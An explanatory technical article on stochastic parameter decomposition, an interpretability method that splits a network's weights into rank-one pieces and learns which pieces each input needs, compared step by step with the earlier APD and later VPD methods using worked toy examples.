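# Stochastic parameter decomposition: finding a network's mechanisms by learning which weights can be removed

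## What it means to decompose a network's weights

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits a trained neural network's weights, the numbers learned in training, into many small pieces that add up to the original weights. It also learns which of those pieces the network could do without on each input. SPD belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what algorithm a trained network runs by looking at its internals. Researchers need parts small enough to study one at a time, but the obvious parts (single neurons, attention heads, whole layers) often take part in several unrelated computations.

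SPD is the second of three closely related methods. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which used gradients to estimate which pieces mattered. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced those estimates with learned ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, April 2026) introduced VPD, an adversarial version that keeps most of SPD and adds stricter tests.

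### Weights, activations and one long vector

A neural network works on vectors, which are lists of numbers. An image or a fragment of text enters as a vector, and each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a grid of numbers called its weight matrix. The layer usually then adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and keeps positive ones unchanged. The vectors computed along the way are the network's activations, and one complete run from input to output is a forward pass. Activations change with every input, while the weights are fixed after training. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares activations to a program's runtime variables and weights to its source code.

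Listing every entry of every weight matrix, one after another, gives a single long vector. This vector has four entries for a network with one 2-by-2 matrix, and about 67 million for the small language model in the VPD paper. Parameter space is the space of all such vectors, so each point in it specifies all of the network's weights.

Any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways. For example, (2, 0, 0, 3) is (2, 0, 0, 0) plus (0, 0, 0, 3). When the vector holds a network's weights, each summand has the same number of entries, so it is also a full set of weights that could be loaded into the same architecture and run. A sum of parameter vectors can therefore be a claim about how the network works. Braun and colleagues argue that a network's mechanisms (the parts of its computation that it uses on some inputs and not on others) should correspond to vectors in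 parameter space, because gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step during training, stores everything the network learns in a single parameter vector. The full vector does everything the network does and the zero vector does nothing, so candidates for single mechanisms lie somewhere in between.

Their example is a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may be spread across many neurons in several layers, but they argue that a single direction in parameter space still represents the fact. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output on inputs that require the fact. On all other inputs, that part of the weights could be set to zero without changing the output. This assumes that much of a network is unused on any given input. Bushnaq and colleagues also assume this in the VPD paper, reasoning that a network that used all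 of its machinery equally on every input would have no separable parts to find.

### Rank-one matrices and what an input uses

The simplest piece of a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column vector and a row vector. Multiplying the row by the input gives a single number, which measures how strongly the input points in the row's direction. The output is the column scaled by that number, so it lies along the same line for every input. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it.

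Take the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3). It is the sum of two rank-one matrices:

- the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), which is the column (2, 0) times the row (1, 0);
- the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 3), which is the column (0, 3) times the row (0, 1).

For the input (1, 0), the first piece produces (2, 0) and the second produces (0, 0), for a total of (2, 0). Halving or deleting the second piece leaves the total unchanged, so in that sense this input uses only the first piece. The input (0, 1) uses only the second, and the input (1, 1) uses both.

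The same matrix can be split in other ways. It is also the sum of the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1.5, 1.5) and the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1.5, 1.5), both of which have rank one. On the input (1, 0) these pieces produce (1, 1.5) and (1, −1.5), which again add up to (2, 0), but now removing either piece makes the output wrong. Both splits are algebraically valid, so the choice between them depends on which inputs the network receives. If it mostly receives (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first split is better, because one of its pieces can be removed on each input without changing the output. If it mostly receives (1, 1) and (1, −1), the second split is better for the same reason. A good decomposition therefore depends on the data as well as the weights, and methods of this family need a sample of inputs.

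In the example the idle piece produced exactly zero, because its row was perpendicular to the input. A piece can also be idle when it produces something that a later step throws away. Suppose a piece pushes a neuron's total to −3 and the neuron applies ReLU. The neuron gives zero, as it would have done had the total been 0, so taking the piece away changes nothing further on. The VPD paper names both routes. For this reason the test of use is the network's final output: a piece is unused on an input if one can scale it down, partly or completely, and leave the output as it was. (SPD turns this into a number between 0 and 1 for each piece and each input, called its causal importance.)

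### Three properties that pull against each other

With a 2-by-2 matrix one can pick the better split by eye. For a real network the preference has to take the form of explicit criteria, and Braun and colleagues set out three, which SPD took over:

- **Parameter faithfulness.** The pieces add up to the weights of the original network.
- **Minimality.** Any one input needs as few of the pieces as possible.
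- **Simplicity.** Each piece contains as little computational machinery as possible. In the SPD paper this means that it involves few weight matrices and has low rank.

The VPD paper lists mechanistic faithfulness as a fourth requirement, meaning that removing any combination of the pieces an input does not need should preserve the output.

Any two of the original three requirements are easy to satisfy if you give up the third. If the whole network is a single piece, the sum is right and every input needs just one piece, but that piece is no simpler than the network. If every individual weight is its own piece, the sum is right and each piece is as small as it could be, but a typical input needs an enormous number of them. The interesting decompositions lie between these two extremes, and a method needs some way to choose among them.

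Braun and colleagues decide how finely to divide the weights using the minimum description length principle, according to which the best account of some data is the shortest one. Suppose a decomposition has C pieces. Naming one piece takes log₂ C bits, and they add α bits for each unit of the piece's rank. The description length for one input is the total over the pieces the network uses on that input. If it uses two rank-one pieces, describing them separately takes 2 log₂ C + 2α bits. Merging them into one rank-two piece reduces this to log₂ C + 2α bits, because only one piece has to be named. But the merged piece takes that many bits even on inputs that need only one of the two original pieces, which would take log₂ C + α bits by itself.

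Merging two pieces is therefore worthwhile only when they work together often enough. If q is the share of inputs that need both pieces, among those that need at least one, the formula gives a break-even point of q = α / (α + log₂ C), ignoring the small change in C. With 1,024 pieces and α = 10, two pieces should merge if more than half of the inputs that need either one need both. At α = 0 everything merges, and the decomposition is just the original network. As α grows without limit, nothing merges and every piece has rank one.

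The researcher chooses α, which sets the resolution of the description; nothing in the network determines it. SPD handles rank differently because it starts from rank-one pieces. But Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the SPD paper that the properties can trade off, so in practice they weight each one and minimise the total. When a paper reports that it has found a network's mechanisms, the finding therefore depends on how the properties were weighted, and it is more convincing if the same pieces turn up across a range of weightings.

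### Superposition

Superposition complicates the picture further. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use "feature" to mean a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space. A layer with d neurons has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, the layer represents more than d features by using directions that overlap. The paper demonstrated this in small ReLU networks and said it was unclear how much would carry over to real ones.

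*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours stored in two dimensions. Red, green and blue are arrows of length 1 in a plane, each at 120 degrees to the others. The reading for a colour is the dot product of the stored vector with that colour's arrow. If only red is present, the reading for red is 1 and the readings for green and blue are −½ each. These negative readings are interference, and a ReLU sets them to zero, leaving only red. If red and green are both present, their readings are ½ each, so the right colours are recovered but weaker. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0.

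So the scheme works as long as few features occur together. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same tradeoff in trained toy models, where a nonlinear decoder suppresses the rare, small interference but also shrinks the true values.

The matrix that reads the three colours back has three rows and two columns, so its rank is two, and a standard factorisation such as singular value decomposition splits it into two rank-one pieces. At least two of the three colours then need both pieces. But the matrix can also be written as three rank-one pieces, one for each colour. When only red is present, the green and blue pieces contribute only the −½ that the ReLU removes, so both are idle in the sense defined above, and each colour alone needs just one piece. To find this structure, a decomposition must be able to use more pieces than the rank of the matrix, and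 both SPD and VPD can. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues offer singular value decomposition as an analogy for their method, except that VPD can use more pieces than the rank and defines a piece by its effect on the rest of the network.

### Splitting weights compared with splitting activations

The more popular approach splits activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes transcoders, which approximate a densely active layer with a wider layer in which few units are active at a time. Sparse autoencoders describe the results of computations, while transcoders describe a computation using a substitute that differs in form from the original layer. Any combination of weight pieces,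 by contrast, is still a setting of the original network. The difference matters most for feature splitting, in which one general unit breaks into ever narrower ones as the dictionary grows. A substitute layer can always have more units, and in the extreme it could have a separate one for each training example. Braun and colleagues give the example of a layer that applies one linear map in d dimensions. A transcoder can keep describing that layer with finer units, but they argue that a decomposition of the weights should stop at a single d-dimensional component, because adding more components would prevent their sum from matching the original weights.

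Components can sum to the original weights and still split features, as a construction in the VPD paper shows. It gives each training example its own component, built so that it alone produces the right output on that example, and adds a last component equal to the original weights minus all the others. The sum is exact and each input needs only one component, but the result is a lookup table unrelated to how the network computes. The APD paper's appendix contains a very similar case. Only a further requirement rules out the lookup table: the output must stay right when the components an input does not need are present or absent in any combination. The lookup table fails this because leaving a few of the other entries on makes the output wrong. If decomposing weights does resist feature splitting, that is mostly due to this requirement rather than to the sum.

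The whole approach also assumes what Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity, which means that if a network has distinct mechanisms, they add together in parameter space. This holds approximately in the toy networks of the APD paper and is consistent with current theories of how networks could compute in superposition. Braun and colleagues regard it as an empirical question for larger networks. The VPD paper acknowledges in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

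## Why gradient attributions were replaced

Any method of this kind needs a way to tell which components an input uses. Testing this directly would mean running the network with every possible combination of components removed, which is 2¹³⁰ (about 10³⁹) runs for the 130 components in one of APD's toy experiments. Braun and colleagues therefore estimated each component's importance from gradients and kept only the components with the highest estimates. In SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues dropped the estimate, the selection, and the penalty that APD used to keep components simple.

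### How APD trains its components

A component in APD is a full-size parameter vector, so it can touch every weight matrix, and it takes up as much memory as the whole network. Training adjusts a set of these vectors in small steps. Each step goes as follows:

1. Run the target model on an input and compute the gradient of each output with respect to every weight, meaning the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes.
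2. Use the gradients to give each component a score, its attribution.
3. Add up the k components with the highest scores, which gives a new set of weights.
4. Run the network on the same input with only these weights, and measure how far its output is from the target model's output.
5. Adjust the components to reduce this difference, along with a loss for failing to add up to the target model's weights and a loss for having high rank.

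Take a component P with entries Pᵢ, in a network with weights θᵢ and d outputs fₒ. Its score on an input is

A = √( (1/d) · Σₒ ( Σᵢ Pᵢ · ∂fₒ/∂θᵢ )² )

The inner sum is a linear estimate of how much removing the component would change output o. Taking the root mean square of these estimates across outputs gives a single magnitude, so a rise in one output cannot cancel a fall in another.

The estimate is exact for a single linear layer. In the earlier example, the matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 3). On the input (1, 0), the piece that produces the whole output of (2, 0) scores √(4/2), about 1.41, and the piece that contributes nothing scores 0, so APD with k = 1 would keep the right piece.

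Computing the scores takes one backward pass (the computation that produces gradients) for every output. That is manageable for a toy model with 100 outputs, but a language model with 50,000 possible next tokens would need 50,000 passes. Braun and colleagues thought random sampling might reduce this to one. They also worried that matching the output was too weak a test, partly because the scores were imperfect, so in some experiments they trained the selected components to reproduce some of the target model's hidden activations as well.

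### When the gradient is wrong about removal

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, but removing a component is usually a large change, so a component can have a gradient of zero even when removing it changes the output a lot. Consider a network that computes min(1, a), where a is never negative, as ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − 1). Let a be a weight of 2 multiplied by an input of 1. The ReLUs give 2 and 1, so the output is 1. If a rises slightly, both ReLUs rise by the same amount and the output stays at 1, so the gradient is 0. A component that holds only this weight therefore scores 2 × 0 = 0, the lowest possible score, although removing it would set a to 0 and reduce the output from 1 to 0.

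Scores can also be too high. If one component adds 4 to a ReLU neuron's input and another subtracts 3, the output and the gradient are both 1, so the component that adds 4 gets a score of 4. Removing that component takes the input to −3 and lowers the output by only 1, from 1 to 0.

Attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each word draws on the others, also has flat regions. A function called softmax turns raw scores into weights that add up to 1. When one weight is already close to 1, small changes to the raw scores barely move it, so the gradient is tiny even if a large change would redirect the attention entirely. Braun and colleagues acknowledged this problem and suggested two solutions. The first was integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the path from zero to the full value. In the min(1, a) example, the slope is 1 as a goes from 0 to 1 and 0 as it goes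 from 1 to 2, so the average is ½, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct answer of 1. The second was to learn a mask for every component on every input during training, which is close to what SPD later did.

Even an exact score for each component by itself would not show the effect of removing several together. If two components each hold a weight of 1, removing either one leaves min(1, a) at 1, while removing both takes it to 0. A method therefore has to test some combinations to detect such effects.

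### How often attributions fail in practice

Bushnaq and colleagues support their case against gradient attributions with earlier work on other uses of the same approximation. Much of that work concerns activation patching, in which a researcher replaces one internal activation with its value on a different input, reruns the network and measures the change. This needs a separate run for every activation of interest, and a single 1,024-token prompt produces about 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the changes at once, with two forward passes and one backward pass.

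Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared these estimates with real patches and found two causes of serious error. The first was the flat softmax, which made many important attention activations in the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia rank far lower by estimate than by true effect. The second was cancellation, which happens when an activation's direct effect on the output nearly offsets its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. A 10% error in the indirect effect turns it into −9.9, and the estimated total drops to 0.1, a tenth of the true value. They reduced both problems by recomputing the softmax exactly and by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time.

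Attribution patching has also performed well in the same literature. Kramár and colleagues found that even the uncorrected version clearly beat every other fast method they tried. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used it to find the subnetworks responsible for particular tasks, and on average across their tasks it recovered them better than existing methods did. Bushnaq and colleagues cite this paper for the claim that attributions are often poor approximations, but its main result is that a rough approximation can still be very useful.

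I think these findings are compatible because they concern different uses of the estimate. Kramár and colleagues recommend it as a first filter. A researcher ranks the candidates by score, runs real patches on the top ones, and discards the false alarms. APD has no such check on the components it leaves out. It also uses the scores to decide which components to train, so an error in the scores affects the components being measured.

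The remaining evidence, on saliency maps, is less direct. These maps highlight the parts of an input, usually an image, that seem to matter for a network's prediction. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the maps change when the network's weights are scrambled or the network is trained on random labels, and found that some methods depended on neither the model nor the data. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed. But the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that maps of the plain gradient changed a great deal when the weights did, as they should. Maps of the gradient multiplied by the input changed less, and the outline of a bird in the test image stayed visible throughout. APD also multiplies a gradient by something else, but by weights rather than pixels, so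 it is unclear how much of this failure applies to APD.

Researchers have kept working on better estimates. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a later version of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients to find more faithful circuits, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) offers a second-order correction, which accounts for curvature as well as slope. But measuring curvature at a = 2 would not help with min(1, a), because the function is constant around that point, so its first and second derivatives are both 0.

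### What a wrong score does to training

Braun and colleagues expected that training the selected components to reproduce the output would raise their attribution scores on similar inputs. This feedback helps if APD has selected the right components, but it can also entrench a mistaken selection.

In the earlier example of min(1, a) with a weight of 2, suppose component A holds 1.9 of the weight, component B holds the other 0.1, and k is 1. Neither component gets any score for this weight. But B also holds an unrelated weight with a small effect on the output, so its total score is slightly positive and APD selects it. Running on B alone, the network outputs about 0.1 where the target model outputs about 1. The reconstruction loss therefore pushes B's share of the weight up towards 1. The faithfulness loss needs the shares to add up to 2, so it pushes A's share down to match. As a result,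 one mechanism is split between A and B, and B also performs an unrelated function.

More training does not fix this, because APD normally takes its gradients from the target model, whose weights never change. This weight therefore contributes 0 to every score on this input throughout training. For their smallest toy model, Braun and colleagues took the gradients from the decomposed network instead, but this did not help in other settings. Bushnaq and colleagues argue more generally that systematic errors in the scores produce systematic errors in training, which can be catastrophic when the correct decomposition is a very small target.

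### Guessing k

APD also requires the user to set k, the number of components to keep per input. In practice k is an average, because APD keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of inputs. One input can have three active components and another none. k can therefore be a fraction. In the smallest toy model it was 0.211, so a batch of 2,048 inputs had 432 active components in total.

Braun and colleagues describe what happens when k is slightly off. One of their toy models has 100 input features, each present 1% of the time, so an input contains one feature on average and k = 1 seems natural. But some batches contain more features than average. APD then has too few active components, and it can lower its reconstruction loss by packing two features into one component. To avoid this, they chose k = 1.28, which was enough for almost every batch. But most batches then had more active components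 than they needed, and APD used the extra ones to spread the computation for some features over several components. When the researchers allowed only one component per input, the error was large for a noticeable share of the features. Training with k = 1 reduced that problem but left more components that each computed two features.

In this toy model, one can calculate the average from how the data was generated, but nobody knows the corresponding number for a language model.

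The two papers disagree somewhat about how much k matters. Bushnaq and colleagues call it hyper-sensitive and blame a poor choice of k for an error in one of APD's published decompositions. Braun and colleagues write in their appendix that the loss coefficients mattered more than k. They also had less trouble with tuning in their larger toy models, and suspected that interference between features made the smallest ones unusually difficult.

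The top-k cutoff causes problems whatever the value of k. A component outside the top k takes no part in the second run of the network, so the reconstruction loss has no gradient with respect to it. The faithfulness loss still changes the component, but that loss depends only on the weights, not on which components the network needs for a given input. A component that APD wrongly leaves out therefore gets no signal that it should have been included. The cutoff is also abrupt. If two components score 0.50 and 0.49 and only one place remains, a tiny change in the scores can swap one for the other and make the output jump. In SPD, the reconstruction loss almost always gives every subcomponent a gradient, including those with a causal importance of 0.

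Braun and colleagues also found that components often died, meaning that no training input could activate them any more. They therefore started with 130 components to find 100. They do not explain why components died, but the reconstruction loss does not train a dead component, which would at least make recovery difficult.

### Why the simplicity penalty shrinks weights

APD's components can have any rank, so it needs a penalty to keep the rank low. Rank is a whole number, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. Braun and colleagues therefore penalised a smooth substitute based on singular values, which are the sizes of the rank-one pieces in a matrix's singular value decomposition. The penalty raises each singular value to a power p, usually 0.9, and sums the results over the active components. At p = 0.9, a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has a penalty of 2, while a matrix with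 a single nonzero singular value of 2 has a penalty of about 1.87, so the penalty favours the lower rank.

The penalty also favours smaller weights. Halving both singular values of the first matrix cuts its penalty from 2 to about 1.07, although its rank is still 2. Suppose a component should have size 1, the loss for getting its size s wrong is (1 − s)², and the penalty is 0.2s (taking p = 1 for simplicity). The total is lowest at s = 0.9, so the component ends up 10% too small.

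Here the penalty conflicts with parameter faithfulness, which requires the components to add up to the original weights. The missing tenth has to go into other components. On an input where those are inactive, it adds nothing to the penalty, which counts only active components. The sum can then be right even though the individual components are too small and contain fragments of each other's mechanisms.

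In APD's results, the components for the superposition models came out roughly 7 to 11% too short. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this shrinkage to APD's penalty on the size of its weights. SPD penalises causal importance instead. An importance of 0.95 only means that one may scale the subcomponent down by up to 5%, so the weights themselves can keep their full size.

For the superposition models, Braun and colleagues suspected that a tradeoff between the simplicity penalty and reconstruction, made worse by interference, led each component to learn small amounts of the others' mechanisms. For the model with 100 features, they attributed much of the shrinkage to the spare places at k = 1.28. The simplicity penalty is therefore a likely cause, but probably not the only one.

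### Which change made SPD more robust?

Bushnaq and colleagues show that SPD works better than APD on toy models. It makes fewer errors with less tuning on the models that both papers study, and it also decomposes two models that APD could not handle, one with an extra identity matrix and one with three layers. The authors hypothesize that SPD does better because it needs no k, its gradients reach every subcomponent, it has no simplicity penalty, and it does not rely on gradient attributions. But SPD combines all four changes with a switch to rank-one pieces, and the paper does not test any of these changes separately.

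Braun and colleagues tried a version of APD without k, which penalised the attributions directly. In early tests it did worse than the top-k version, for reasons they could not identify. This suggests that k was not the whole problem, although they did not explore the alternative thoroughly. They also tried restricting each component to rank one within each layer of a two-layer model, while keeping k at 1.28. This almost completely stopped APD from spreading a feature over several components. A rank-one matrix also cannot fully compute two features. So some of SPD's advantage may come from using rank-one pieces rather than from how it estimates importance.

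Neither paper compares APD's scores with the measured effect of removing each component, so it is hard to tell how much the gradient errors harmed the results of these experiments. The toy models contain no attention, so they can't have the softmax failure that Kramár and colleagues found in language models. The reasons for dropping gradient attributions are therefore mainly examples like min(1, a) and evidence from larger networks, where I expect the errors to matter more.

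## Splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces

SPD gives each weight matrix its own set of C subcomponents. For a matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns, the approximation is

W ≈ U₁V₁ + U₂V₂ + … + U_C V_C

Each U_c is a column of d_out numbers, each V_c is a row of d_in numbers, and their product is a rank-one matrix of the same shape as W. Training adjusts the columns and rows, while the target model's weights stay fixed. A subcomponent covers only one matrix, but using zeros for all the model's other weights turns it into a full vector in parameter space. Subcomponents from different matrices can therefore add up to a larger component of the kind APD trained directly.

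### What U and V do

For an input vector a, subcomponent c computes h_c, the dot product of V_c with a, and outputs U_c multiplied by h_c. It therefore reads from the direction V_c and writes to the direction U_c. The outputs of all C subcomponents sum to the output of the whole matrix.

In the earlier example of three colours stored in two dimensions, the matrix that reads the colours back has one row for each colour. For the red subcomponent, V is red's arrow and U is (1, 0, 0), so this subcomponent measures how far the stored vector points towards red and writes the result to the first output. The readings are the values of h for the three subcomponents.

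Ablation takes little compute in this form, because multiplying h_c by a mask before the writing step scales the subcomponent by that mask. Each input can then have its own masks without a separate weight matrix, and in a language model the masks can differ from one token to the next.

Doubling U_c and halving V_c leaves their product unchanged, and so does flipping the sign of both, so the length or sign of either vector alone is arbitrary. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues measure how strongly a subcomponent responds to a token by multiplying h_c by the length of U_c, which makes the numbers comparable.

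### How many subcomponents to allow

C must be at least the rank of W for the sum to match W exactly. It can also be larger than the number of rows or columns, and SPD needs this to separate features in superposition, as with the three colours. The smallest toy model in the SPD paper stores five features in two dimensions, using a matrix with two rows and five columns. The matrix has rank at most 2, but with five subcomponents, each can hold one column and read one feature. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 20 subcomponents, and 15 of them shrank to almost nothing.

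The user still has to choose C, but a wrong choice does less harm than a wrong k did in APD, provided that C is large enough. On a toy network with two layers and 100 input features, SPD started with 400 subcomponents per matrix and still found one for each feature in the matrices that feed the neurons. The run on the one-layer version started with exactly 100 per matrix, so it could not have found more than 100, and its count of 100 is weaker evidence than the count from the two-layer run.

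For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues recommend starting with too many subcomponents and checking the average causal importance of each one after a trial run. A sharp gap usually separates the subcomponents that matter for some inputs ("alive") from those that matter for almost none ("dead"). They found that training works best when the starting number, C, is within about a factor of two of the true number. Their own main run was outside this range, starting with 38,912 subcomponents across 24 matrices and ending with 9,972 alive.

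Each layer of this model has six weight matrices, each with a rank of up to 768, so the ranks in one layer could total 4,608. The second layer has only 848 alive subcomponents. If its matrices are close to full rank, most of their rank must lie in dead subcomponents or in a remainder that the subcomponents fail to capture. The decomposition therefore implies that much of this layer's weight structure hardly affects the output on the training data.

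Some parameters stay outside the decomposition. A layer usually adds a constant, called a bias, after multiplying by its matrix. One could decompose biases like other weights by treating each bias as an extra column of its layer's matrix and appending a 1 to every input. For simplicity, Bushnaq and colleagues followed APD and kept the biases as a separate component that is active on every input. In the VPD paper they also left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. The 24 matrices they decomposed hold about 28 million of the model's 67 million weights.

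### Making the pieces add up

SPD uses the same faithfulness loss as APD, which is the mean squared difference between the target model's weights and the sum of the subcomponents:

L_faithfulness = (1/N) · Σ ( W_ij − Σ_c U_ic V_cj )²

The outer sum runs over every entry of every matrix, and N is the number of weights in the target model. Suppose the whole network is the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), and the subcomponents add up to the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2.8). One entry is off by 0.2, so the loss is 0.2² / 4 = 0.01.

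This loss depends only on the weights and treats them all equally, so an error of 0.2 in one weight adds the same amount to the loss whether it affects the network's output on every input or on none. Training must also balance several losses, so this one rarely reaches exactly zero. The network with every mask set to 1 therefore only approximates the target model, and no subcomponent accounts for the difference.

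VPD closes this gap with an extra piece for each matrix, called a Δ-component:

Δ = W − (U₁V₁ + U₂V₂ + … + U_C V_C)

In the example, Δ is the matrix with 0.2 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere. The subcomponents and Δ add up to W exactly throughout training, because Δ is defined as W minus the sum of the subcomponents.

An exact sum is therefore no longer evidence of a good decomposition. A Δ-component can have any rank, so it could contain a large part of the network's computation. The last component of the lookup table described earlier was such a remainder. Bushnaq and colleagues guard against this by fixing the causal importance of every Δ-component at 0. The output then has to stay right for every mask value from 0 to 1. In the example, the input (0, 1) should produce 3 in the second position. With the mask at 0 it produces 2.8, so the reconstruction loss penalises the 0.2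 in Δ if that output matters later in the network.

They also kept the faithfulness loss, now as a penalty on the size of the Δ-components, because the reconstruction losses are imperfect. Before the main training run, they trained for 400 steps on this penalty alone, so that the subcomponents would already sum to nearly the original weights. At the end of training the mean squared error was 0.0000024, which is a typical error of roughly 0.0015 per weight. Some of this error was probably unavoidable, because the model's query and key matrices, which determine how much each token attends to the others, measure 768 by 768 but had only 512 subcomponents each. A sum of 512 rank-one matrices cannot equal a matrix of rank higher than 512.

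The remainder has a small effect. With every subcomponent fully on, removing the Δ-components raises the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.72. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the target model had already reached a loss of 2.72 after about 82% of its training.

### What the pieces cost to store

The memory saving is easiest to see in the one-layer toy network, which computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. It has two matrices to decompose, one 50 by 1,000 and one 1,000 by 50, with 50,000 weights each. The following figures are calculated from the published sizes; neither paper reports them.

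- A full-size APD component covers both matrices and takes 100,000 numbers, so 100 components take 10 million.
- A subcomponent takes 50 + 1,000 = 1,050 numbers. With 100 for each matrix there are 200 in total, which take 210,000.

SPD's pieces therefore take up about 48 times less memory, and only about twice as much as the original weights. The small networks that predict causal importance add 49 numbers per subcomponent, or 9,800 in total.

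A full-size piece of a matrix takes d_out × d_in numbers and a rank-one piece takes d_out + d_in, so the saving grows with the size of the matrix. The largest of the 24 decomposed matrices in the VPD paper measure 768 by 3,072. For these, a full-size piece takes about 2.4 million numbers and a rank-one piece takes 3,840, which is more than 600 times fewer. All 38,912 subcomponents together take about 121 million numbers, while 9,972 full-size components (one for each alive subcomponent) would take about 280 billion.

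Rank-one pieces solved APD's storage problem, but at this scale the network that predicts which pieces an input needs is larger than all the pieces combined. VPD replaces the small networks that predict causal importance with a single transformer, which has about 540 million weights by the same kind of arithmetic. That is more than four times the size of the subcomponents and eight times the size of the target model.

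### How many times the network has to run

Each training step in SPD needs several forward passes on the same batch of inputs:

1. one pass of the target model, to get the correct output;
2. one pass with random masks on the subcomponents of every matrix;
3. one pass for each matrix, with random masks on that matrix alone (the layerwise loss).

A network with L matrices therefore needs L + 2 passes per step, assuming one random sample of masks, which Bushnaq and colleagues found sufficient. The one-layer toy network has two matrices and needs 4 passes, the three-layer version has six and needs 8, and the language model has 24 and would need 26. Each masked pass also requires a backward pass to compute gradients. This still takes far less compute than APD, which runs one backward pass for every output.

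The layerwise passes become a problem as networks get deeper. Doubling the number of layers doubles both the number of these passes and the time each one takes, so the total work roughly quadruples.

VPD avoids this with subset routing, which combines the masked passes into one. For each token, it picks a whole number between 1 and L at random, chooses that many matrices, and masks only those. A batch contains 64 sequences of 512 tokens. With 24 matrices, about one token in 24, or 1,365 per step, has exactly one masked matrix, and about as many have all 24 masked. The rest have between 2 and 23 masked, which SPD never tested.

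These tokens do not exactly reproduce the layerwise test. Other tokens have different matrices masked, and attention can carry some of their errors to a token with only one masked matrix. But Bushnaq and colleagues argue that subset routing covers a greater variety of ablations than the layerwise loss and takes only one pass.

Each step now needs two passes regardless of depth, one through the target model and one with random masks. VPD's worst-case masks added three more in the published run, making five instead of 26. According to the VPD paper, deeper models may need more steps to find good worst-case masks, so the number of passes could again depend partly on depth.

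### What rank-one pieces cannot express

SPD has to split any mechanism of rank higher than one into several subcomponents. In the one-layer toy network, it splits the matrix that connects the neurons to the output into 50 subcomponents. Many of these are active even when the input contains only one feature, so Bushnaq and colleagues interpret them as a single mechanism of rank 50. If so, the individual subcomponents have no meaning of their own, because when all 50 are always used together, any other 50 rank-one matrices with the same sum would work equally well.

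SPD also splits up mechanisms that span several layers. In the two-layer toy network, neurons in both layers help compute each feature's function, so SPD returns a separate subcomponent from each layer, whereas APD could put both in one component. The researchers could match up the subcomponents because they knew which functions the network computes, but doing this for a language model requires a grouping procedure.

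SPD penalises causal importance separately for each subcomponent, so a mechanism spread over two matrices is penalised twice. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this favours mechanisms confined to one layer, as APD's simplicity penalty did. They suggest that a subcomponent could instead span every matrix in the network, with rank one in each, but they did not try this.

Separate masks can also make a mechanism look more important than it is. Suppose two pieces of one mechanism add +1 and −1 to the same output on some input. Removing the whole mechanism leaves the output unchanged, but removing either piece alone changes it by 1. Neither piece can then have a causal importance of 0, although the mechanism as a whole could. Bushnaq and colleagues note that masking the pieces separately is stricter than masking a whole component, but do not know whether this causes substantial problems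 in practice.

A rank-one piece is not necessarily simple, either. Suppose a subcomponent writes to two ReLU neurons with U = (1, −1). When h is 2, it writes (2, −2), and only the first neuron is active. When h is −2, it writes (−2, 2), and only the second is active. A single rank-one matrix therefore drives two neurons that may serve unrelated purposes. Splitting it into one piece for each neuron would not reduce the importance-minimality loss, because each input would still need one piece. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some language model decompositions, where a subcomponent did one job when h was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. VPD therefore penalizes subcomponents that are active too often, which encourages them to split.

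## Defining and predicting causal importance

A subcomponent counts as active on an input when its causal importance g is above zero. SPD needs a definition of which values of g are acceptable and a way to find them without testing every combination of ablations.

### The range of allowed masks

Suppose a subcomponent has causal importance g on some input. SPD may then multiply it by any mask of the form

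m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. With g = 0.3, setting r to 0, 0.5 and 1 gives masks of 0.3, 0.65 and 1. With g = 1 the mask is always 1, so the subcomponent stays fully on. With g = 0 the mask can be anything from 0 to 1.

Each subcomponent has its own g and its own r. Choosing a value of r for all of them replaces each weight matrix W with

W′ = m₁U₁V₁ + m₂U₂V₂ + … + m_C U_C V_C

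In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues require the network with these new matrices to give approximately the same output as the target model on that input, for every choice of the r values.

For two subcomponents, the allowed pairs of masks fill a rectangle. At one corner, (1, 1), both subcomponents are fully on. At the opposite corner, (g₁, g₂), both masks are as low as the causal importances allow. The output has to stay about the same throughout the rectangle. With thousands of subcomponents, the rectangle becomes a box with thousands of dimensions, and the same requirement applies.

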